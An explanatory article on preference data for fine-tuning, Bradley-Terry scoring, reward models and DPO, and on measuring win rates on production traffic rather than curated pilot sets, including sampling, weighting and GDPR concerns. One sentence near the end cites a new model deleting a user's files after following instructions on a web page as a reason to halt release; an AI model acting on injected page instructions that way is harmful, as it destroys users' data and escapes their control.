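# Human preference data for fine-tuning generative models, and how to evaluate quality on production traffic

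## What preference data is and what production traffic means

Human preference data records which of two outputs from a generative model people judge to be better. The outputs may be answers, stories, pictures or computer code. Developers use these judgements to fine-tune models, which means training them further after their main training, and to decide whether a new model improves on the one already in service. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

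Production traffic is the set of requests a model receives once people are using it. Each preference judgement concerns a particular request, and the requests a developer shows judges may differ greatly from those in production traffic.

### From a request to a judgement

A preference pair is two outputs for the same request, with a judgement of which is better. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, gives an example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. One output describes morning cloud, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The other says in one sentence that it is not particularly cold. The data record holds the input, the output that the judge preferred and the output that the judge did not.

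The chosen answer is often only better than the one it was compared with, as Lambert notes. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the choice. OpenAI describes the two outputs as a correct and an incorrect response, which is too strong for most preference data.

The San Francisco record also has an empty list of tools, and the input contains no weather report, so the temperatures have no visible source. A judge who reads only the question would probably pick the detailed answer, but might well not if they knew that the model had no way to look up the weather.

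### The Bradley-Terry model

Before an algorithm can train on a choice, it has to turn the choice into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score and treats a judgement as a noisy reading of the difference between two scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Suppose the detailed San Francisco answer scores 2 and the short one scores 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so about 73 judges in 100 should choose the detailed answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

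The formula also links the probabilities of separate comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then requires that A beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or 3.5 to 1). Real judges may not follow this rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the model, that only score differences matter and that preferences are transitive, and reports that both are violated in practice. Lambert still regards the model as a useful approximation that often works well. The model also cannot represent ties, a limitation that *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) points out in a study of rankings, where the same formula scores whole language models on users' votes.

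### Two ways to train on the pairs

One way to use preference data is to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs as people would. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small layer that produces a single number for a request and its output. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen output beats the rejected one. With the San Francisco scores at 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had reversed the scores, the loss would be 1.31 and the push to correct them nearly three times as strong. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person sees most of these outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal as the average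 reward minus a penalty, which is a constant, β, times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the same goal, which has a known best solution. That solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both outputs in a pair answer the same request, so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and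 the scores can be calculated from the language model's own probabilities. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

A small calculation shows what β does. At the start both scores are zero and the predicted chance of the human choice is 0.5. Say that training makes the detailed answer four times as likely as before and the short one half as likely. With β at 1, the predicted chance rises to 0.89 and the pair has little more to teach. With β at 0.1 it rises only to 0.55, and the algorithm keeps pushing. A low β therefore lets a model travel further from its earlier behaviour, which is why OpenAI describes high values, on a scale from 0 to 2, as the conservative ones. (OpenAI is winding down the service that the guide describes, and existing customers can start new jobs only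 until 6 January 2027. Nothing in the method depends on that service.)

For either route, it matters which model produced the outputs that the judges compared. On-policy data consists of judgements of outputs from the model in training or a very recent version of it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses the term in the stricter sense from reinforcement learning, where the model generates new outputs with its current parameters as training proceeds, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. Lambert reports that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, to include outputs from the current family of models, and considers such data particularly important because each model has its own writing habits.

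The evidence for that advice is mixed. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, while off-policy pairs worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture outperformed either alone. Developers therefore have less reason to discard old pairs if their users mostly want help with stories than if they want working code.

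### Win rate

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's. It depends on how ties are counted, so the rule needs to be stated. Suppose a new model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 56% if ties are dropped, and 45% if only outright wins count. A careless reader will take the 45% to mean that the new model is worse.

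Zhang and Ranganath define win rate as the judge's average probability of preferring one model's output to a competitor's over a distribution of requests. The evaluator chooses the requests and the two models, and collects the judge's preferences from paid annotators, users or a reward model standing in for people. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, win rate is the only measure that both follows the judges' preferences and weights every case by how often it occurs. That is a strong argument for using win rate, and it also means that a win rate reported without a description of its requests is incomplete.

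### The production distribution

The production distribution is the set of requests, with their full context, that a deployed model receives, in the proportions in which they arrive.

"Full context" includes much more than what the user types. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines a model's input as a whole conversation, including OpenAI's system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results that tools return. Messages can contain images or audio as well as text, and a system or developer message lists the available tools. Users may not know that the system and developer messages exist, or that ChatGPT's software cuts parts of the history when a conversation grows too long. A log of what users typed is therefore an incomplete record of their requests. If a sentence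 in that log is separated from its system prompt and an attached contract, it becomes a different request with a different best answer.

The words a user types are often a small part of the input a model receives. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found that the average input grew from about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2024 to over 6,000 by late 2025, and that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000.

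The context also includes the model's earlier replies, so changing the model changes the requests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started two training runs from the same model, one with prompts from the latest model's traffic and one with prompts from earlier models' traffic. It then compared the results in an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to one of two models. Training on the recent prompts raised engagement by 10.6% among users who engaged at all, with a 1.6% gain in how regularly users engaged. Engagement measures use, not quality, but the comparison shows that conversations with an old model are an imperfect substitute for conversations with the current one.

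A full description of production traffic also covers the languages people write in and who the users are. Meta's model sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model, which favoured English replies to Hindi prompts until they collected extra preference pairs. An English evaluation set could not have revealed this fault. The same question may call for different answers for a nurse and a worried parent, and a few heavy users can send a large share of all requests.

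The proportions of different uses in production traffic depend on the unit counted. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT and kept each conversation up to the sampled turn, so a conversation with thirty user turns has thirty times the weight of a conversation with one. *State of AI* counts tokens instead, and reports that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. But programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If that ratio holds across the traffic, half of the tokens come from only a fifth to a quarter of the requests.

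Growth on that scale within a year also means that a description of production traffic needs a date. It needs a defined scope too, because its findings apply only to the traffic included. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but left out Temporary Chats, employees' use, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming product Codex, everything sent through the API and every conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best describe the conversations that remained.

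### Training prompts, evaluation prompts and the pilot

A project usually has three sets of prompts, each used for a different decision, though developers often speak as if there were only one.

Training prompts are used to decide how to change the model, so they do not need to mirror traffic. Nie and colleagues picked reinforcement-learning prompts on which the model's responses scored poorly or varied widely in score. When they curated traffic, they also capped any single character at 3% of conversations and made sure that at least 10% of the samples were opening turns. These choices are sensible for training, but they make the average result on the training prompts a poor guide to quality on ordinary traffic.

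Evaluation prompts are used to decide whether to release the new model. They have to be separate from the training prompts, or the model can score well by memorizing answers. Meta's team kept the two apart, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, divided theirs by user so that nobody's requests appeared in both. If the result is to describe traffic, the prompts must also come from traffic in known proportions. Developers, researchers or vendors can also curate a set by writing or picking prompts by hand. Williams and colleagues observe that tests before release commonly rely on prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts expose rare failures well but give little idea of how often failures happen.

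A pilot is a small first round of prompts, outputs and judgements, used to decide whether to continue. It can establish that judges understand the instructions and that the data fits the training software. Lambert describes a similar stage when teams buy preference data from vendors. A contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The pilot's win rate is often the first number available, but a team should be cautious about quoting it if they plan to discard much of the data behind it.

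A new model's win rate on a chosen set of prompts can differ from its win rate on the requests users send. Suppose the model wins 70% of comparisons on writing requests and 40% on coding requests. A pilot with equal numbers of each gives a win rate of 55%, but if traffic is one-fifth writing and four-fifths coding, the win rate on traffic is 46%. A developer who relied on the pilot would release the worse model, even if every judgement in the pilot was correct. In general, the traffic win rate minus the pilot win rate is a sum over all groups of requests, in which each group contributes its win rate times its share of traffic minus its share of the pilot, with the subtraction done first. The result is zero if the shares match or if the model has the same win rate in every group.

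That sum assumes that the requests within each group are alike. If the pilot's coding prompts each ask for one short function, but the coding requests in traffic include 20,000 tokens of an existing program, correcting the shares will not make the result accurate.

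## Why a curated pilot set can give the wrong answer

A pilot set can give the wrong answer because it has the wrong mix of request types, because its requests differ from real ones of the same type, or both. An invented comparison of a new model with an old one on three types of request shows the two errors separately. One type, long follow-ups, covers requests in which a user comes back to correct or extend earlier work.

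| Type of request | New model's win rate | Share of pilot | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified hard tasks | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Everyday requests | 52% | 30% | 40% |
| Long follow-ups | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| **Win rate on the whole set** | | **61.6%** | **47.8%** |

The new model looks clearly better on the pilot but is slightly worse on production traffic. A larger pilot with the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

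Write p for each type's share of the pilot, q for its share of production traffic, and w for the new model's win rate on that type. Then

pilot win rate − production win rate = Σ (p − q) × w(pilot) + Σ q × (w(pilot) − w(production))

The formula comes from adding and subtracting Σ q × w(pilot), the result the pilot would have given with the proportions of real traffic. The first sum, the mix gap, is the correction for shares from the writing and coding example, with the sign reversed. Here it is 35 − 5.2 − 16 = 13.8 points. This is the whole difference because the table assumes the model does equally well on pilot and production requests of the same type.

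The second sum, the within-type gap, applies when that assumption fails. Suppose real everyday requests are vaguer than the pilot's, and the new model wins only 49% of them. Suppose too that real follow-ups have longer histories, and it wins 34% of those. The within-type gap is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.2 points, and the win rate on traffic falls to 43.6%.

A developer who knows the traffic shares can remove the mix gap by weighting each request type by its share, as long as the pilot has some requests of every type. This increases the margin of error, because the ten long follow-ups in a pilot of 100 prompts now count for half of the result. The corrected 47.8% has a margin of about 17 points either way, compared with about 9 for the uncorrected figure. To remove the within-type gap, the developer needs requests from traffic.

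Something close to this reversal has happened in practice. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes a Russian-language model that T-Tech trained for more than 200 internal applications. One round of training taught the model to obey explicit constraints, such as a required format. Its score on a public set of hard prompts rose from 92.45 to 94.88, while its score on a set built from the company's traffic fell from 66.00 to 64.34. A developer who watched only the public score would have missed this drop. The two sets require very different work. Classification and information extraction make up most of the company's traffic, and before that round the model's answers averaged 259 tokens on the company's set and 1,332 on the public one. The evidence is limited, because the drop is under two points and a language model did the judging. The company's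 set also only roughly matches its traffic, because the team deliberately included fewer of the most repetitive requests.

### How the differences arise

**Selection for difficulty or polish.** People building a pilot set want prompts that separate good models from bad ones, so they pick hard prompts and drop trivial, garbled or ungradable ones. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 20,000 sessions with coding agents from June and July 2026 and compared the coding requests with SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from reported issues in public software projects. Bug fixing accounted for 67.4% of the benchmark tasks but only 13.8% of the live coding requests that had a task type. Nearly half of the live coding requests had none, often because users combined several aims. The true share is therefore uncertain, but the unlabelled requests would have to be very unusual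 to close the gap. Statistical distance measures can express such a mismatch as one number, but they don't show which model it favours.

Even when prompts come from production traffic, people still select which ones to include. Shi and colleagues matched their benchmark to the traffic's task types, but their admission rules still exclude trivial edits, requests whose context they could not recover and work that needs private systems. *RealClawBench* (2026) started from 76,155 logged sessions of developers using the OpenClaw agent. Cleaning and quality filters removed 91% of them, and the final benchmark has 281 tasks. A set that excludes trivial edits will probably not show that a new model has become worse at correcting one typo without changing anything else.

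How polished the prompts are may also matter. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite prompts from three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 imagined people, and kept only versions that still contained the information needed for the answer. Most of the styles lowered the tested models' scores.

**Missing context and history.** A judge who sees a question without its background has to guess what the user needed. For *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends partly on whether the user has high blood pressure. Malaviya and colleagues added details like this as short follow-up questions and answers, and asked people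 and model judges to compare responses with and without them. With context, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among models and about 3 to 5 among people, and the winner changed for some pairs of models. Removing context can therefore change the verdict as well as add noise, but the models date from 2024 and the context was synthetic, so a developer today can't use these results to predict which way a ranking will move.

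**Prompts written by the people who built the model.** Builders know what their system can do and what its documents contain, so their test questions tend to fit both. Questions that a language model generates from those documents also tend to fit them. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology with 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, one of which was just "Timetable?", averaged 6.8.

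The chatbot has to find the right page before it can answer. On generated questions, a search that combined meaning with exact keywords put the right page in its top five results 89.6% of the time, against 84.9% for a search by meaning alone. On the students' questions, the figures were 52.7% and 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inversion of the ranking, but only 165 student questions had a page to find, so the new lead amounts to three questions and it is safer to treat the two methods as tied. A tie still changes the decision, because the combined search took 2.70 seconds per question and the simpler one took 1.57. Scores also fell after Kucia and Gawlik adjusted for the different mix of topics, which suggests that the searches did worse on students' questions than on generated questions of the same type. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored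 54.5% on the students' questions.

**Requests nobody thought of.** Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of students' questions, but the generated set had no such category. Almost half of the students' questions had no fixed page with the answer, usually because they needed live or personal information or were too ambiguous. A good chatbot would have to decline, ask a question or refer the student to a person, and none of the generated questions tested whether it could. In the formula, a request type missing from the pilot has a share of traffic but no pilot win rate, so reweighting can't account for it.

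Large logs suggest that a hand-written list leaves out many of the requests found in real traffic. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), fewer than 0.4% of a million search requests from AI agents closely resembled a question in any of four well-known benchmarks. This gives some idea of how much a hand-written list misses, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since four sets of questions could hardly come close to most of a million varied requests.

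A small pilot set also becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly tunes against it. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a model, none of them better than the old one, and measures each variant's win rate against the old model on the same 100 prompts. Each win rate will typically be about 5 points above or below 50%. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will average nearly 58%, though less if the variants are so similar that they do well by chance on the same prompts. The team then releases the highest-scoring variant and finds no improvement.

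In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) review 28 deployments and argue that tuning systems to nearly solved benchmarks widens the gap between scores and usefulness. Their position paper does not measure how much of the gap comes from tuning. Public test sets have a related problem when their answers leak into training data. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain notes that OpenAI stopped reporting one version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models could reproduce the known fixes from memory. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, draws its test tasks from its own engineers' sessions and replaces them every few months. This reduces leakage and keeps the tasks up to date with changes in the work, but they still come from the people who build the product.

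### RealSWE: what happens when coding requests are short

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, isolated part of the within-type gap by changing how a request was written while keeping the task the same. They started with SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to have recorded. They took the opening request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. For instance, 523 were plans that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had drafted and that were logged as the user's turn. Removing such material left 718 requests.

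That was the right choice for studying how people write, but a deployed agent also receives the machine-written requests, so the 718 are not a sample of production traffic.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the content of each request into categories. The categories for a bug were the failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else. For a new feature, they were the feature, the motivation and anything else. GPT-5.4 did the same for 1,229 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench. Sparse requests, which state the problem and add at most miscellaneous detail such as a link, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks. Only 5.4% of the real bug requests stated the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks.

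For the experiment, Kim and colleagues chose 381 benchmark tasks whose descriptions covered every category. They cut and reworded the descriptions to match the mix and style of the real requests, but left the code and tests unchanged. Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times.

All seven models solved fewer tasks when given realistic requests, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. MiniMax M3 had the smallest drop, 4.0 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for new features.

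The order of the models changed too. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and passed Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. MiMo's average score went from one point below Qwen's to half a point above it. Kim and colleagues report a larger shift of 3.7 points, but that measure counts a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two of three attempts. The margin of error for that shift runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Their data therefore give a buyer no reason to pay more for Qwen, which is a weaker claim than saying MiMo is better.

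To find out which missing information lowered scores most, the researchers removed one category at a time for four of the models. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug request lowered scores by 8.0 points on average. Removing the miscellaneous detail, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered them by only 1.8 points for all three together. Rewording alone had no consistent effect, which seems to contradict Truong and colleagues. The tasks may explain the disagreement. A coding agent can consult the program when a request is badly worded, whereas Truong and colleagues rewrote the passages from which models had to extract their answers.

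Some of the loss may come from the tests, which check for the behaviour specified in the full description. An agent that never saw that description can solve the problem sensibly and still fail. Jain similarly complains that public coding benchmarks tend to penalise correct solutions that the benchmark authors did not expect. Kim and colleagues also left out the strongest models available in 2026, and their agents could not ask the user questions. Real users can often describe the behaviour they want in one sentence, so the loss in practice may be smaller for an agent that asks when it needs to.

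### Climate benchmarks and real questions

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, found gaps of both kinds in a subject where no test can settle the answer to most questions. They collected 6,070 real questions about climate change. About half came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public logs of conversations with language models, and the rest from ClimateQ&A, a specialised system used by members of the French public. They compared these with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a graduate-level benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Experts checked one part of the benchmark. Another language model labelled each question by topic, what the user wanted and what form of answer would suit.

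The ClimaQA benchmark was far narrower than the questions users asked. The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than among real questions, and ClimaQA had almost nothing on climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about. Up to 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users mostly needed paragraphs and itemised lists, whereas most ClimaQA answers are a value, a brief statement or a choice from a list.

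Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison within atmospheric science alone, and the differences in purpose and form remained. Reweighting ClimaQA by topic would therefore leave much of the mismatch.

The three sources of real questions had very similar topics, so the result probably does not depend on the quirks of one website. People who allow researchers to publish their conversations may still differ from those who refuse. A bigger limit is that Liu and colleagues compared questions and did not score any models, so their work does not show whether a different model would win on the real questions. Choosing a climate assistant for the public by its ClimaQA score would be a mistake, even though ClimaQA is not a bad test of scientific knowledge.

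Both this study and RealSWE used only the first message of each conversation, so they provide no evidence about long follow-ups, which caused most of the harm in the invented example.

### The case for curated sets

Liu and colleagues also explain that real questions are hard to use in benchmarks because they are open-ended and depend on context, which makes reference answers hard to obtain in large numbers. An expert who writes a question can write the answer with it, and a grader can then mark a thousand responses quickly and consistently. Real requests can sometimes have known answers too. Cursor takes code that its engineers adopted and traces it back to the request that produced it, and T-Tech had annotators check model-written answers for classification and extraction. But both methods favour certain requests. Cursor's leaves out requests that never led to usable code, which may be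 the ones where a better model would help most.

Curated sets are most useful for rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for these, even though replayed traffic predicted the frequency of more common failures better than selected hard prompts did. In OpenAI's experiments, replay could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. A tester who suspects the failure can spend an afternoon writing fifty prompts that try to provoke it.

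New abilities have no traffic. Before a company lets its model operate a web browser, for example, its logs contain no browsing requests, so somebody has to write them. The logs probably also lack requests for tasks the old model did badly, because users learn not to ask for them. A representative sample of last month's traffic will then undervalue a model that mainly improves on those tasks.

Outsiders also need curated sets. OpenAI points out that laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with academics or safety organisations, because the conversations are private. Even if they could, win rates on different companies' traffic would not be comparable, because each company's traffic reflects its own customers, whereas a public set gives everyone the same questions.

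Hard prompts also make better use of judges' time. If two models both handle most everyday requests well, many comparisons between them reveal little. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports that difficult test items distinguished and ranked models better than randomly chosen ones, where "better" means closer to the ranking on the full pool the items came from. This advantage carries over to production only if that pool resembles production.

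### Which decisions each kind of set can support

Deciding whether to replace the model that everybody uses requires a production-representative set, because the decision depends on average quality over real requests. Estimating how often something goes wrong also requires one. A curated set can justify stopping a release, for example if it shows that the new model deletes a user's files when following instructions on a web page, even if that model has a win rate of 55%.

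During development, a curated set is often better for checking whether a change did what its designers intended. T-Tech's training on constraints raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 0.787 to 0.827, but the company needed the set built from its traffic to see where the model had got worse. A team that consults a curated set every day should keep a separate set for the final decision, or it may choose a variant that scored highest by chance.

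An average over traffic can hide a drop in quality for a small group of users. If requests in Hindi make up 1% of traffic, a 30-point fall in their win rate lowers the overall figure by only 0.3 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this distributional concealment. A production-representative set is as prone to it as any other unless the developer reports results for each group and samples enough requests from the small ones.

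A pilot, including one from a vendor, can also show where to collect more data. In the invented example, the 40% win rate on ten long follow-ups was too uncertain to support a decision, but it was a good reason to collect a few hundred more long follow-ups before release. If the larger set disagrees with the pilot, the developer should compare the win rates for each request type. If they are similar, the pilot had the wrong proportions of each type, and reweighting its results is enough. If they differ by more than chance would explain, someone should compare the pilot's requests with real ones by reading both.

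## Drawing an evaluation set from production traffic

A production-representative set is a sample in which the developer knows each request's chance of selection. The developer can use those chances to weight the results so that they describe all traffic. Conversations picked from the logs because they are interesting cannot be weighted this way, even though they are all real.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its models, lists test sets that do not reproduce production traffic patterns as a design mistake. However, it also suggests mining logs for good test cases, and its examples take production data from users' feedback. Both methods favour requests that caught someone's attention. In the case of feedback, a user who rates a summary has at least read it and formed an opinion.

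### The decision and the population

The team should first write down the decision the set has to support, such as whether a new model should replace the old one for all users of a writing app. The population is then the requests the new model would receive if it were deployed. If the company plans to give the model only to free users, the population excludes paying customers' requests.

The decision also determines how many comparisons the team needs. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of independent comparisons. That is 3.1 points for 1,000 comparisons, 2 points for 2,400 and 1 point for 9,600. A team that would switch models for a one-point gain therefore needs nearly 10,000 comparisons to detect it.

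### Turns, conversations or users

Next the team chooses what to sample, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose an app has 100 users. Ten heavy users send 36 requests each in a month and the other ninety send four each, so each group sends 360 requests in total. The new model wins 60% of comparisons on the heavy users' requests and 45% on the other users' requests.

If the team samples turns uniformly, half of the sample comes from the ten heavy users and the win rate is 52.5%. If it samples users and then takes one turn from each, heavy users make up a tenth of the sample and the win rate is 46.5%. If it samples conversations, and heavy users' conversations have twelve turns while other people's have two, the win rate is 47.1%.

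All three figures are correct but describe different things. The first describes the average request, which is probably what a company that charges by the request wants to know. The second describes the average person, which a company that sells subscriptions and worries about cancellations has more reason to care about. A sample of turns can serve both purposes if the log keeps each user's total number of turns, because the team can weight each turn by one divided by that total. In this example, light users' turns make up half of the sample but carry 90% of the weight, so the figure for the average person is less precise.

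A team that samples conversations must also choose which turn to show the judges. Always choosing the first turn is simple but excludes every follow-up. Choosing one turn at random includes follow-ups, but a given turn in a twelve-turn conversation is then one-sixth as likely to be chosen as one in a two-turn conversation, so the weights need to account for this difference.

### Who and what is missing

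The logs a team is allowed to sample rarely cover all production traffic. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to train its models unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. It uses inputs and outputs from its business products and API to improve its models only if the organisation chooses to share them. OpenAI says this shared data helps it measure model quality and plan future evaluations. An evaluation set drawn from that data represents only the organisations that volunteered. Law firms are probably less likely to volunteer than game companies, so the set would contain few contracts.

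Feedback buttons can distort the log further. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five allowed some use of consumers' conversations for improvement by default. With at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Users who opted out then appear in the log only through conversations they rated. Excluding those conversations from the evaluation set avoids this bias and respects the user's original choice.

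Other gaps come from product features such as file attachments. OpenAI left conversations with attached files out of the replay sample described earlier, so it cannot be used to detect whether a new model has become worse at reading attached contracts.

The team can work out how much a gap matters. Suppose a fifth of the population is missing and the new model wins 53% of comparisons on the rest. The overall win rate is then 42.4 points (0.8 × 53) plus a fifth of the win rate on the missing requests, so it falls below 50% only if the model wins fewer than 38% of those. A rate that low is unlikely if the missing requests resemble the others, but if they are all long documents, the team should find some to test.

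### Permission to read the conversations

When people judge the outputs, strangers read users' conversations. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* states that a limited number of authorised staff and service providers may read content to improve the models, unless the user has opted out, and that OpenAI may send selected portions to outside firms for annotation. All five companies in the comparison by Christakis reserve some right to have people read chats. Only Google, for Gemini, directly warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The comparison covers only what the companies publish, not what they do internally.

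In the European Union, a developer needs a legal basis for this under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, sets three conditions for companies that want to rely on their own interests instead of consent:

- The interest must be legitimate. Improving a product can qualify.
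- The processing must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim. Hand-written prompts are less intrusive than real conversations, so a developer should be able to explain why they would not answer the question. Evidence that a curated set has already pointed the wrong way would help.
- The processing must not harm users' rights and interests disproportionately, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

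CNIL illustrates the last condition with an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations. Those clients expect confidentiality, so the platform needs their consent. People talking to a chatbot may have different expectations, and one factor CNIL considers is whether the service already used AI. Still, a chatbot for people in distress is probably closer to the coaching platform than a coding assistant is. CNIL also recommends safeguards, such as an easy-to-find way for people to object in advance without affecting their use of the service.

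CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026) covers the annotation itself. Developers must tell people that annotation takes place and should limit access to authorised persons. As good practice, they should name the organisation that does the work. If a subcontractor has teams outside the EU, the notice must mention the data transfer. Most of the examples are labels that describe people, such as a diagnosis. A preference judgement compares two outputs, but the judge still has to read the conversation, so the same concerns about access apply if it contains personal data.

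Labels for sampling need care because, as CNIL warns, an annotation can reveal health, ethnic origin or political opinion even when the source data is not in a sensitive category. The GDPR prohibits processing such information unless an exception applies. A team that sorts conversations into groups such as "depression" or "asylum claims", and keeps a link to the account, may have created sensitive data about its users. Removing those conversations protects the users but makes the set unrepresentative of people who ask for help with those subjects, and the team should document this limitation.

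### The time window

The sampling window should cover whole weeks, because people ask for different things on workdays and at weekends. It should also avoid unusual periods, unless the decision concerns them. For example, a sample from the last two weeks of August will contain few requests for homework help. Tsymboi and colleagues explain that T-Tech sampled a month of queries to match its production cycle, which is a sensible rule for a company that updates its model regularly.

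A longer window collects more examples of rare requests, but older examples may no longer be typical. It also gives users more time to delete conversations, and they probably delete embarrassing or sensitive ones first. Within the window, the team should sample each day in proportion to its traffic. If it takes the first 1,000 eligible requests after midnight, most will come from countries where people are awake at that hour.

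### Uniform and stratified samples

In a uniform sample, every request in the log has the same chance of selection, and the plain average estimates the win rate on traffic. This is the safest default, but small groups get few comparisons. If 5% of traffic is legal drafting, a uniform sample of 1,000 requests will contain about 50 from that group, and by chance it could easily contain 37 or 63.

To take a stratified sample, the team divides the log into groups, called strata, and decides how many requests to draw from each. For example, a team might have three strata and collect 1,000 comparisons.

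| Stratum | Share of traffic | Comparisons | New model's win rate | Requests that each comparison represents, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 70% | 500 | 52% | 1,400 |
| Coding | 25% | 300 | 48% | 833 |
| Legal drafting | 5% | 200 | 35% | 250 |

Counting all 1,000 comparisons equally gives a win rate of 47.4%, and the new model seems slightly worse. But legal drafting makes up 20% of the comparisons and only 5% of the traffic. As with the pilot earlier, the remedy is to weight each win rate, w, by its share of traffic, q:

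weighted win rate = Σ q × w = 0.70 × 52% + 0.25 × 48% + 0.05 × 35% = 50.2%

If n is the number of comparisons in a stratum, the margin of error is

1.96 × √( Σ q² × w × (1 − w) / n )

which comes to 3.4 points. The two models are therefore about equally good on traffic as a whole, and a team that forgot the weights might have rejected the new one for no reason.

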